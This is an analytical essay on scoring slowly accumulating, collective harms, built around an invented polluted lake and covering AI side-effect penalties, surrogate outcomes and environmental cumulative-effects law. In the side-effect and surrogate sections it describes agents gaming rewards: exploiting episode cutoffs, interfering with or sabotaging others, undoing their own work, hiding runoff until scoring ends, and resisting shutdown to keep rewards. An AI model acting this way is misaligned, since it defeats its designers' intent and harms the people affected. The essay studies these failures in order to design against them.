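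Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, and the account does not depend on a group's guilt. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards victory, without supposing that it will decide the election. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (Nefsky 2017) says that an act can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way. The difficulty is explaining why helping gives anyone a reason to act when the result will be the same regardless. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* criticises the account, and Asker's *The problem of collective impact* (2023) argues that it fails the conditions Nefsky set for a general solution.

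### What one farm's unit scores

The lake has a sharp threshold by assumption, so vagueness is not an issue there. Suppose the farms run for a year and the harm is the number of days the water is toxic.

| Farms | First toxic day | Toxic days in the year | Toxic days avoided if one farm never releases anything | Average toxic days per farm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80 | 286 | 9 | 11.4 |
| 24 | 89 | 277 | 12 | 11.5 |
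| 21 | 151 | 215 | 215 | 10.2 |
| 20 | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scorer who accepts the inefficacy argument gives every unit a score of zero. On the exact facts, the marginal effect of a single unit is also zero. With 25 farms, the stock on day 80 is about 1,001.7, so if any one of the 2,000 units released by then had been held back, the lake would still have turned toxic that day. But if one farm had held back its units on both day 79 and day 80, the stock would have been about 999.7 and the lake would have lasted another day. If that farm had released nothing from the start, the lake would have lasted nine more days.

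Kagan's method gives a contribution a positive score when the contributor doesn't know exactly where the threshold is. Suppose the estimate of the toxic level could be off by a few dozen units either way. The stock rises by about 5 units on day 80, so a unit released that day has roughly a 1 in 5 chance of making the lake toxic a day sooner, which gives it a score of 0.2 toxic days. Only a fifth of a unit released on day 1 is still in the water by day 80, so that unit's score is 0.04. One farm's scores for the 80 days add up to about 8, close to the 9 days the lake would have gained without that farm.

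One farm decides whether the lake turns toxic at all only if exactly 20 others are releasing. A farmer who thinks any number of other farms from 0 to 24 is equally likely puts the chance of being decisive at 1 in 25, as in the butcher's shop, but one who can count 24 others releasing puts it at zero, as Budolfson would expect. If the farmer knows how many farms are releasing but thinks the toxic level is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 1,250 units, the chance is again 1 in 25, because one farm accounts for 50 of those units.

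The average share is simpler. Dividing 286 toxic days by the year's 9,125 releases gives each unit about 0.03 toxic days, regardless of the date or what anyone knows. Parfit shows how such shares can mislead. Suppose that four people must all cooperate to save 100 miners, and that one of them could instead save 50 people elsewhere. If she leaves, all 100 miners die, yet leaving seems to do more good because her share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives. Similarly, in a lake with 21 farms, each farm's share is about 10 toxic days, but any one of them could prevent all 215 by closing. In his 1988 draft, Parfit accepts shares only where the average and marginal effects are equal.

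A score for taking part in a harmful pattern would mark each release as wrong from the first day if the farm's owner knows that enough other farms are releasing too, but it would not measure how much harm the release does. Parfit's definition of the responsible group does not pick out a single group when there are 25 farms. The lake stays safe if any five stop, so there are 53,130 smallest groups. The natural fix is to include every farm that belongs to at least one of them, which means all 25. On Nefsky's account, a release helps to make the lake toxic as long as enough farms might still stop to prevent it. If 21 other farms are certain to continue, one more farm's unit is superfluous. If the lake had only 20 farms, a release would not be wrong under either approach.

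Of these scores, the expected marginal effect is the best guide to whether one farm should hold back, because it is zero when holding back would achieve nothing and large when holding back would save the lake. Calculating it requires a forecast of what the other farms will do. It also treats the other farms' behaviour as fixed, which is a mistake when all 25 agents are copies of one model, because retraining that model would change every farm's releases at once.

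## Slow accumulation and the choice of baseline

To calculate one farm's effect on the lake, a scorer has to compare the lake with a baseline. The baseline could be the lake before the farms opened, the lake as it would be now if this farm had never released anything, or the lake as it would be if this farm had skipped only today's release. When a harm builds up slowly, these baselines give very different answers.

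### Stocks, thresholds and recovery

Some harms come from a flow. A noisy generator disturbs the neighbours only while it runs, so scoring each hour's noise captures all of the harm. Other harms depend on a stock, the amount that has accumulated, and can continue long after the flow stops.

Getting back below a threshold also takes time. Once all 25 farms have brought the lake's stock close to its ceiling of 1,250 units, closing six of them makes the water safe again only after 89 days. If only five close, the water never becomes safe, because the stock falls towards the threshold without dropping below it.

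A system with *hysteresis* does not return to its earlier condition when the pressure on it returns to its earlier level. In some shallow lakes, nutrients cloud the water, plants on the bottom die for lack of light, and the water stays cloudy even after the nutrient supply falls because no plants hold the mud in place. Suppose toxic water in the invented lake kills plants that were absorbing the pollutant, so the lake loses only 1% of its pollutant a day whenever it holds 1,000 units or more. Fifteen farms would then hold a healthy lake at 750 units and a toxic one at 1,500. Closing five of the 25 farms before day 80 would have protected the lake permanently, but once it is toxic, 16 have to close before it can recover.

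A scorer that tracks the stock therefore also has to know that crossing the threshold costs more than the first toxic day.

### Small decisions and shifting baselines

People lose things this way without choosing to. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his main example, the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only way to reach the town in all weathers. People drove, flew or took the bus when conditions were good, and relied on the train when they weren't. The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped taking it in good weather.

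Each traveller had compared two ways of making one trip, assuming the train would still be there for the next. The railway had to make a single decision about whether to run trains at all. Kahn argued that if a hundred customers each choose x, and the market responds with one large decision equal to 100x, those customers might still have voted against the large decision. As a test, he proposed asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If the pledges exceeded what people were spending on tickets, ticket sales had understated the railway's value. Kahn relied on introspection to claim that the pledges would have been higher, and closing the line was a mistake only if they would also have covered the cost of running it.

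In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist William Odum (1982) applied the idea to the environment. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through the conversion of hundreds of small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, though he cites no survey. In Florida, developers and officials added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time. Together these reduced the flow of water into the Everglades and made its fires hotter, though nobody had chosen either result, and Odum could not see how to reverse the damage. He wanted higher levels of government to set limits on small decisions. He was pessimistic about this remedy because agencies often leave such decisions to lower levels by default, and a ruling on one tract of land is politically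 easier than a plan for a region.

Even someone who does look at the total can underestimate the loss by starting the comparison too late. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described the *shifting baseline syndrome*, in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures decline from there. If stocks fall by 20% in each of five generations, no generation records a collapse, but only about a third of the fish are left. Pauly recommended using old anecdotes, such as one about a fisherman in the 1920s who was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

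A legal assessment of what a new project would add to existing damage requires a choice of baseline. Designers of AI agents faced the same choice when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room also wants it not to break a vase on the way, but cannot list everything else in the world that the robot should leave alone. One answer is a general penalty for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as

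r(s(t), a(t)) − β · d(s(t+1), s′(t+1))

where s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase because the detour costs little, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. It works if only the agent's actions change the environment. Otherwise it creates an incentive for *interference*, where the agent stops events it should leave alone. Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt to prevent this.

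The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline can reward *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase breaks in the world where the agent did nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

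The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase is penalized once for the rescue, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back where it was.

### Measuring the deviation

A designer also has to choose d. An obvious choice is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, but this treats all irreversible changes alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead asks how many states have become harder to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes. The deviation is then the average loss over all states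 z in the set S:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

*Attainable utility* replaces states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. For each goal, it compares the best score the agent could get from the current state with the best it could get from the baseline. It then averages the absolute differences, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in grid worlds, simulations on a board of squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's path, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where it is stuck permanently. Agents that used plain reachability took that route under every baseline, while agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility pushed the box aside. Both of those latter measures still led agents to take the sushi when combined with the starting-state baseline, but they performed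 well in all three main tests when combined with the stepwise baseline.

### A falling vase and an open door

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is still intact, so a comparison with the baseline shows no damage. By the time the vase hits the ground, the fall is part of the baseline. The vase would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that last step, so this comparison shows no damage either.

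The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. After each action, the designer runs one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state. In the first, the vase falls and breaks, and in the second, the agent is still holding it. This difference shows up as soon as the agent drops the vase, so the agent is penalized before the vase breaks.

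Rollouts fail in the second example. An agent must open the door to leave the house and go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

1. The agent opens the door. In the rollout from this state, it stands idle, the door stays open and the vase breaks. In the rollout from the baseline, the door was never opened and the vase survives. The agent pays for a broken vase.
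2. The agent now chooses between closing the door and walking away. The baseline for this step is to stand idle beside an open door, in which case the vase breaks anyway. Walking away therefore costs nothing extra.

The agent has already been penalized for the vase, so it has no incentive to use a step to close the door. If the penalty covers improvements as well as losses, as attainable utility does, closing the door adds to the penalty, because it saves a vase that would have broken by default.

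The rollout assumes the agent will do nothing more. So the penalty for opening the door covers an accident that the agent could still prevent, and the baseline for the next step treats the same accident as inevitable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that such a rollout also gives the wrong result for a jump, because it doesn't let the agent prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's real policy instead.

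Comparing with inaction from the start penalizes both accidents. If the agent had never acted, the first vase would still be upstairs and the second would be standing in a closed house. Each broken vase therefore counts as a deviation, however many steps after the agent's action it breaks, as long as scoring continues until then. The agent can still avoid the second penalty by closing the door.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended this baseline in 2020, after favouring the stepwise one in 2018. They combined it with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Suppose a future task is to reach some state, which would take n steps from where the agent is now and n′ steps from the baseline state. In a deterministic world, one without chance, the task contributes

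γ^max(n, n′)

to the agent's reward, before weighting. If the agent has broken a vase, tasks that need the vase are impossible, n is infinite and the contribution falls to zero. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, n′ is infinite and the contribution is zero whatever the agent does, so taking the sushi gains nothing.

The paper defines an interference incentive as existing when, with the reward for the agent's own task set to zero, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, no policy can earn more than the baseline, so the incentive disappears. In the sushi test, the agent interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. These results used exact calculations, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network that approximated the calculations reduced side effects on that puzzle from 3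 per episode to about 1.

### What a long memory costs

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the conveyor belt are both offsetting. Closing the door is desirable because the agent opened it only to get to the store, but putting the vase back defeats the purpose of the task. Switching from a baseline that goes back to the start to the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both actions.

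Krakovna proposed using the task reward to make the distinction. If the agent earns reward only while the vase is off the belt, it no longer gains by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of staying in the rewarded state. Rewarding the agent for staying in a state also gives it a reason to resist shutdown, which would end those rewards. Many tasks also have no single finished state to reward. The discussion below *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted as Vika (2020), includes another option. The designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. This handles both the belt and door examples. But if the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline also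 restarts at every step, which makes it the same as the stepwise baseline.

Offsetting also becomes more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that other people may have made plans around a change the agent made long ago. If an agent diverted a stream and families have since built houses on the dry land, restoring the stream would flood them. As a compromise, they consider having the agent compare its plan for the next several steps with doing nothing over the same period. This would encourage it to close a door it has just opened, but not to reverse old changes. However, the comparison would miss any harm that takes longer than that period to appear.

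Random events can reintroduce an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let those accidents happen but still be discouraged from breaking the vase itself on other occasions. If its baseline is an average over possible outcomes, the vase is usually intact there, so the agent has a reason to stop the person. The right comparison is with a world in which the agent was idle and all other random events turned out the same way. A simulator can reproduce those events by reusing the same random numbers, but the paper offers no way to do this in the real world.

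Long comparisons are also fragile. Many real systems are chaotic, so a world in which the agent acts will soon differ from the idle world in many ways that don't matter, such as the weather. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent to do nothing if the penalty is heavy, and to cause real damage if the penalty is light enough to let it act.

Inaction is not always a safe comparison either, and the stepwise baseline does worse when it isn't. If a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing is then comparing it with a crash, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

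### One farm, four comparisons

The choice of baseline changes one farm's score in the lake by a factor of a thousand. On day 80, a farm's deviation depends on the comparison as follows:

| Baseline | Deviation on day 80 |
|---|---|
| The lake before any releases | 1,002 units |
| This farm has never released anything | 40 units |
| This farm stopped releasing 30 days ago | 23 units |
| This farm skips today's release | 1 unit |

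The starting-state comparison attributes the pollution from all 25 farms to one, and gives that farm's agent a reason to sabotage the neighbours. The stepwise comparison shows 1 unit on day 80, the same as on day 1. Rollouts don't help, because the extra unit washes away in the simulation and the difference between the two futures shrinks from the first day. Only the comparison with inaction from the start shows the farm's real share of the stock, which is 40 units. Restarting the baseline after each reward would lose that information if the farm earns money every day.

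Even the long comparison can fail if it measures toxicity instead of units. One farm's presence changes whether the lake is toxic only from day 80 to day 88. After that, the lake is toxic with or without that farm, so the deviation is zero. The same is true of every other farm. A designer who controls all 25 agents can use a baseline in which none of them has ever released anything, and the deviation then lasts as long as the lake is toxic. This penalizes the group but doesn't settle how large each farm's penalty should be.

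### After 2021

Most experiments on these penalties date from 2018 to 2021, and at the end of that period Lindner and colleagues called offsetting an unsolved problem. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that penalizes the agent at each step only for the change in its distance from the baseline. With a constant discount factor, the penalties add up to a total that depends only on the distance at the end. The same cancellation lets a history-difference score represent any harm. The proposal avoids penalizing one broken vase repeatedly, but it suits stocks less well. A farm that polluted heavily but stopped early enough for the lake to recover by the final day would receive almost no total penalty, even if the lake had been toxic for months.

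Researchers still choose the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because this baseline penalizes each effect once and never penalizes doing nothing. A single penalty is reasonable for a broken vase, but a unit of pollutant can do harm every day it stays in the water, so its single penalty has to be high enough to cover all those days. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reuses attainable utility as one of several ranked objectives for an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down.

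The methods have not spread far beyond simple environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says this is partly because they depend on observing the state of the world, which an agent in an open environment can't fully do. The methods also measure the wrong thing for many aggregate harms. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and future-task rewards protect the agent's own options. Turner similarly conceded in a comment on Krakovna's post that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect the calculation. A farm agent with no use for clean water could likewise poison the lake without losing any option it values.

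*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for language-model agents' unrequested side effects in tests run after training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility to such agents. They compare several overseers' scores for a proposed action with the same overseers' scores for a cautious default in the same situation. Whatever earlier actions have already added to a stock is therefore present on both sides of the comparison.

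## Harm that arrives after the episode ends

Even the comparison with inaction from the start works only if scoring continues until the harm occurs, and training often stops too soon. The episode may end before the harm occurs, or discounting may shrink the harm until it barely affects the return. Even if the harm occurs during the episode and keeps its full weight, it may be impossible to tell which actions caused it. Each problem needs its own remedy, because lengthening the episode doesn't change the discount factor, and neither a longer episode nor weaker discounting identifies the actions responsible.

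### Stopping the clock on day 30

The lake's episodes last thirty days and end with the stock at about 568 units. A policy that will make the water toxic on day 80 gets the same harm score as one that releases nothing.

An agent that knows when scoring will stop can learn to exploit the cutoff. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. If the agent can see how much time is left, its best plan is to wait in A and jump on the last step. If it can't, its best plan is never to jump. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall had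 the simulation continued.

Such behaviour is fine if the task ends there. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, separates *termination*, after which there is nothing more to gain or lose, from *truncation*, where the designer ends the episode although the task could continue. An agent in a race of fixed length should plan for exactly that many laps, but if only the training episode is ending, it should drive as if the race will go on. The thirty-day lake episode is truncated, because the pollutant is still in the water on day 31.

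### Estimating what comes after

The usual repair for truncation is to add an estimate of everything still to come. For the thirty-day episode, the return becomes

G = r(0) + γ r(1) + … + γ^29 r(29) + γ^30 v(x(30))

where v(x) is the estimated return from stock x onwards. The agent learns v from single transitions. After each one, it moves v(x) towards r + γ v(x′), where x′ is the next day's stock. With this correction, Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it then kept hopping for at least a million.

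A clumsy robot falls over soon enough that even short episodes include the harm it should learn to avoid, but the lake episodes never include a toxic day. Suppose the agent starts by estimating zero future harm at every stock. Each transition it sees has a harm of 0 and leads to a stock with an estimated future harm of 0, so the target for the harm part of the return is always 0 and the estimate never changes. The estimate fits all the data perfectly, and another million episodes from a clean lake would not correct it.

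Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states. If a simulator allows it, some episodes for the lake could start at 878 units, the level on day 60 with 25 farms. The lake turns toxic on the twentieth day of these episodes, so v(878) comes to include the harm. Episodes that start at 568 units end at 878, and v(878) is added at the cut-off. Episodes that start with a clean lake end at 568, and v(568), which now includes the harm, is added in the same way. The penalty therefore reaches the first day's releases even though no episode lasts longer than thirty days. But the simulator must already contain the toxic level of 1,000 units, so this method can't reveal a threshold that nobody knows about.

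### What discounting leaves

If the episode instead lasts a year, the harm falls inside it but is still discounted. Seen from the start, harm on day 80 keeps 0.99^80, or about 45%, of its weight at a daily discount factor of 0.99, and less than 2% at 0.95. For an agent deciding at the start whether to install filters on all the farms, $1 million of damage on day 80 would justify spending about $450,000 at a factor of 0.99, but less than $17,000 at 0.95.

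Discounting matters less if the agent can adjust every day. On day 79 the harm is one day away and keeps at least 95% of its weight under either factor. Cutting total runoff from 25 units to 20 then would still keep the lake below the threshold. Discounting does the most damage when the decisive action comes long before the harm and can't be undone, as with asbestos.

A designer can raise the discount factor, but this has drawbacks. With a factor of 1, the return from a task that never ends can grow without limit. In Pardo and colleagues' tests, agents that weren't given the remaining time often failed badly at a factor of 1, because states that looked identical to them led to very different total rewards depending on how soon the episode ended. Discounting harm more slowly than reward creates another problem, endless procrastination, as in Pitis's example of work and play.

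### Harm without a traceable cause

Even if the episode is long enough and the discounting is light, a penalty on day 80 doesn't show which of the identical releases mattered, so the agents need to compare runs with different releases. If one farm skipped a tenth of its releases at random, the lake would turn toxic about a day later, and in a real lake a wet week could easily hide that difference. Courts face a similar problem when a worker develops a disease decades after exposure to a hazard at several firms.

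Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, have the same difficulty. A platform can see that someone has stopped visiting, but that person may have received thousands of recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) identifies this as one reason it is hard to train directly on *retention*, meaning whether users keep coming back. Its alternative is to train on what users do soon after a recommendation. This gives more data and a shorter gap between cause and effect, but it helps only if the early behaviour predicts retention.

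### Surrogates

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. For example, cancer researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival because measuring survival itself could take years.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the late outcome and X whatever researchers knew about the person beforehand. The criterion is

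P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

Once you know a patient's tumour size and history, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict survival any better. This fails if the treatment also affects survival in a way that tumour size doesn't reflect.

One measurement rarely captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their index is the expected late outcome given the early ones:

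μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Researchers estimate μ from older records that follow people to the end, even if those records don't say who was treated. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups. The difference equals the average long-term effect under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same X, treatment is as good as random.
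- Surrogacy: Prentice's criterion holds.
- Comparability: people with the same early results and the same X have the same distribution of late outcomes in the old records and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a 1980s job training programme in California, using nine years of data on the participants. They treated Riverside as the new experiment and built the index from records from three other places. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table shows what researchers would have estimated earlier, in percentage points.

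| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so the simple average after six quarters was nearly double the true figure. The index was much too low after one quarter but close after six. Nobody could have known that six quarters were enough without the nine-year result.

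The full data also let the team check the assumptions. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed a statistical test but comparability failed. The index still gave a good answer, which is encouraging, but researchers can't count on that. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters are consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues also prove that the assumptions cannot be tested in the usual situation, where the late outcomes of the new experiment are still missing.

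The lake shows how comparability can fail. With 22 farms, it holds about 500 units of pollutant on day 30 and is toxic for 247 days of the first year. A second lake, with 25 farms, loses 3% of its pollutant a day. It also holds about 500 units on day 30, but its stock levels off at 833 and it never turns toxic. An index built from the first lake's records would give a false alarm for the second, and an index built from the second lake's records would miss the danger in the first.

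### The heart drugs

In a notorious case, medicine treated the suppression of extra heartbeats after a heart attack as a surrogate for survival, and the surrogate failed. Many patients have these extra beats, which begin in the lower chambers of the heart. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. It therefore seemed that a drug that suppressed them would save lives.

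The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began testing this in 1987. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if the drugs had already reduced their extra beats. The trial's organisers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. In the final count, reported by Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial with another drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

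A per-step signal based on extra beats would have scored each dose as a success. The drugs must also have affected survival in a way the count of extra beats didn't capture, so Prentice's criterion failed. The trial's investigators did not know the mechanism.

Doctors can also generalise too far from a failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied the CAST result to many heart conditions that the trial never studied. The trial enrolled only high-risk patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years.

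A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment works entirely through it. People with a lot of free time tend to use a platform more and stay with it longer, so past data will exaggerate how much increased use improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such hidden causes could lead a platform to adopt a change that raises engagement but lowers retention. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the surrogate index for cases with hidden causes.

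### Podcasts and the sixty-day wait

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) shows how an algorithm can learn from a slow outcome without waiting for all of it. A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it tries. In this paper, the options are new podcasts on Spotify. The reward is the number of days on which a listener returns to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it, so it takes about two months to measure in full.

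The algorithm starts with what happened to 200 earlier shows. With a single early measurement, its estimate of a new show's final average would be

m + k(e − ē), with k = C / (S + N/M)

where m is the average final result of past shows, e is the new show's early result among M listeners, and ē is the typical early result. C measures how closely early and final results moved together across past shows, S is how much early results varied between shows, and N is how much they varied between listeners to the same show. A strong early result therefore raises the estimate more if it predicted success in the past and if many listeners contributed to it. The real model does this for all the days observed so far. The algorithm then draws a plausible value for each show from its current beliefs and recommends the show with the highest draw, so uncertain shows still get a chance.

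Predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations with real listening data, a version that waited for complete results had none to guide its choices for the first two months. Another version, which optimized only for whether listeners came back on the second day, did well for about a month but then stopped improving because it had settled on a few inferior shows. The version that used each day's data as it arrived performed nearly as well as a hypothetical one that received complete results immediately.

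In an extended paper also called *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) removed the information from past shows, and the algorithm then did about as badly as the one that waited. Early data were useful only because other shows had already completed the sixty days. Spotify now uses this approach in its recommender system.

Podcasts are also an easy case, because each early day of listening counts toward the final total. An extra heartbeat before a death, or a release of pollutant before a toxic day, is not part of the later outcome in this way.

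Other systems described as long-term optimize over much shorter periods. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on the discounted return of a whole session instead of on immediate reactions. This improved its estimated long-term results, but the return still excludes any harm that appears after the user leaves.

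### When an early measurement is good enough

Online platforms have tested surrogates more often than almost anyone. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) found that an index agreed with two-month results in about 95% of 200 tests at Netflix. However, most of those tests showed no significant effect, which makes agreement easier. The index missed 35% of the changes that the two-month results would have supported, and 21% of the changes it identified as worth making were not supported by those results.

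Short-term effects can reverse later. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

To rely on a surrogate, a safety team first needs past cases that someone has followed to the end, including cases that went badly. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms usually end obviously bad experiments early, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. A surrogate for harm is therefore likely to be weakest for the harmful changes that a safety team most needs to detect. A developer that replaces its AI model every few months will also never have a five-year record of the current model.

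The relationship between the early measurement and the late outcome must also stay the same. The experts thought an index learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm. Even for notifications, an index can go out of date as the experiments change.

Finally, the surrogate must still predict the long-term outcome after it has been optimized. People who are active on day 7 may tend to be active on day 60, but if a team sent everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity would rise and no longer predict day-60 activity well. Training an agent on a surrogate creates constant pressure to raise it in ways that weaken its predictive value.

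Agents scored on the lake's stock at day 30 could get a perfect score by keeping all their runoff in ponds and emptying the ponds on day 31. The lake would then turn toxic on day 63 instead of day 80, because none of the runoff would have washed out or broken down in the ponds. Measuring the ponds as well would close this loophole. Athey and colleagues likewise recommend using several surrogates, so that a clickbait advert can't look successful on clicks alone. But the designer has to think of the ponds first, whether to measure them or to include them in a simulation that shows agents the later consequences of their actions. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can reveal whether a surrogate still works.

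## How environmental assessment counts combined effects

An official has to decide whether to license a dam before most of its effects appear, and the river may already have ten other dams on it. Environmental agencies have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They use *cumulative effects assessment*, in which they judge a project by what it will do in combination with everything else that affects the same place.

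The American version comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects that they build, fund or permit, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects. An agency that expects significant effects writes an environmental impact statement. If it is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, which commonly ends in a "finding of no significant impact".

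In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules for every federal agency. The rules defined an action's cumulative impact as its incremental impact added to those of other "past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Cumulative impact*, 2010). The other actions count no matter who takes them, so they can include a private factory as well as a federal dam. Cumulative impacts can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

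### From the farm to the lake

The Council explained how to apply this definition in a 1997 handbook, which opens with the chapter *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*. The invented lake shows how the method works. Suppose 19 farms are already operating, the lake has settled at 950 units of pollutant, and a 20th farm applies for a permit. One farm adds at most 50 units, so a review of the new farm alone would find no significant impact. A simple cumulative assessment has six steps:

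1. Choose the resource to protect. Here it is the lake's water.
2. Set limits in space and time. The handbook's advice is to follow natural boundaries instead of county lines, and to widen the area until the effects no longer matter. The assessor therefore includes all the land that drains into the lake, and looks several months ahead because the stock takes that long to settle.
3. List the actions that affect the resource. These are the 19 existing farms, the 20th, and a 21st whose owner has already applied.
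4. Choose a baseline. The usual one is "no action", which here means that the agency refuses the permit and the lake stays at 950 units.
5. Add up or model the effects. With 20 farms the stock climbs towards 1,000 units without reaching it. With 21 it heads for 1,050, and if both new farms open on the same day, the lake turns toxic on day 35.
6. Compare the result with a threshold. The lake can take the 20th farm only if the 21st never opens.

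The most important change is that a cumulative assessor starts by asking how much more the lake can take, where a developer's consultant would naturally ask how the project will change it. Government is rarely organised to answer the assessor's question. The handbook cites a report that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

Adding up effects is often harder than it is for the lake. Irrigation, household use and industrial cooling may all draw down the same groundwater, and their effects simply add. But two pesticides can do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, while other effects partly cancel. Effects also accumulate when a second disturbance arrives before the place has recovered from the first. Loggers can cut a forest indefinitely if it regrows as fast as they cut it.

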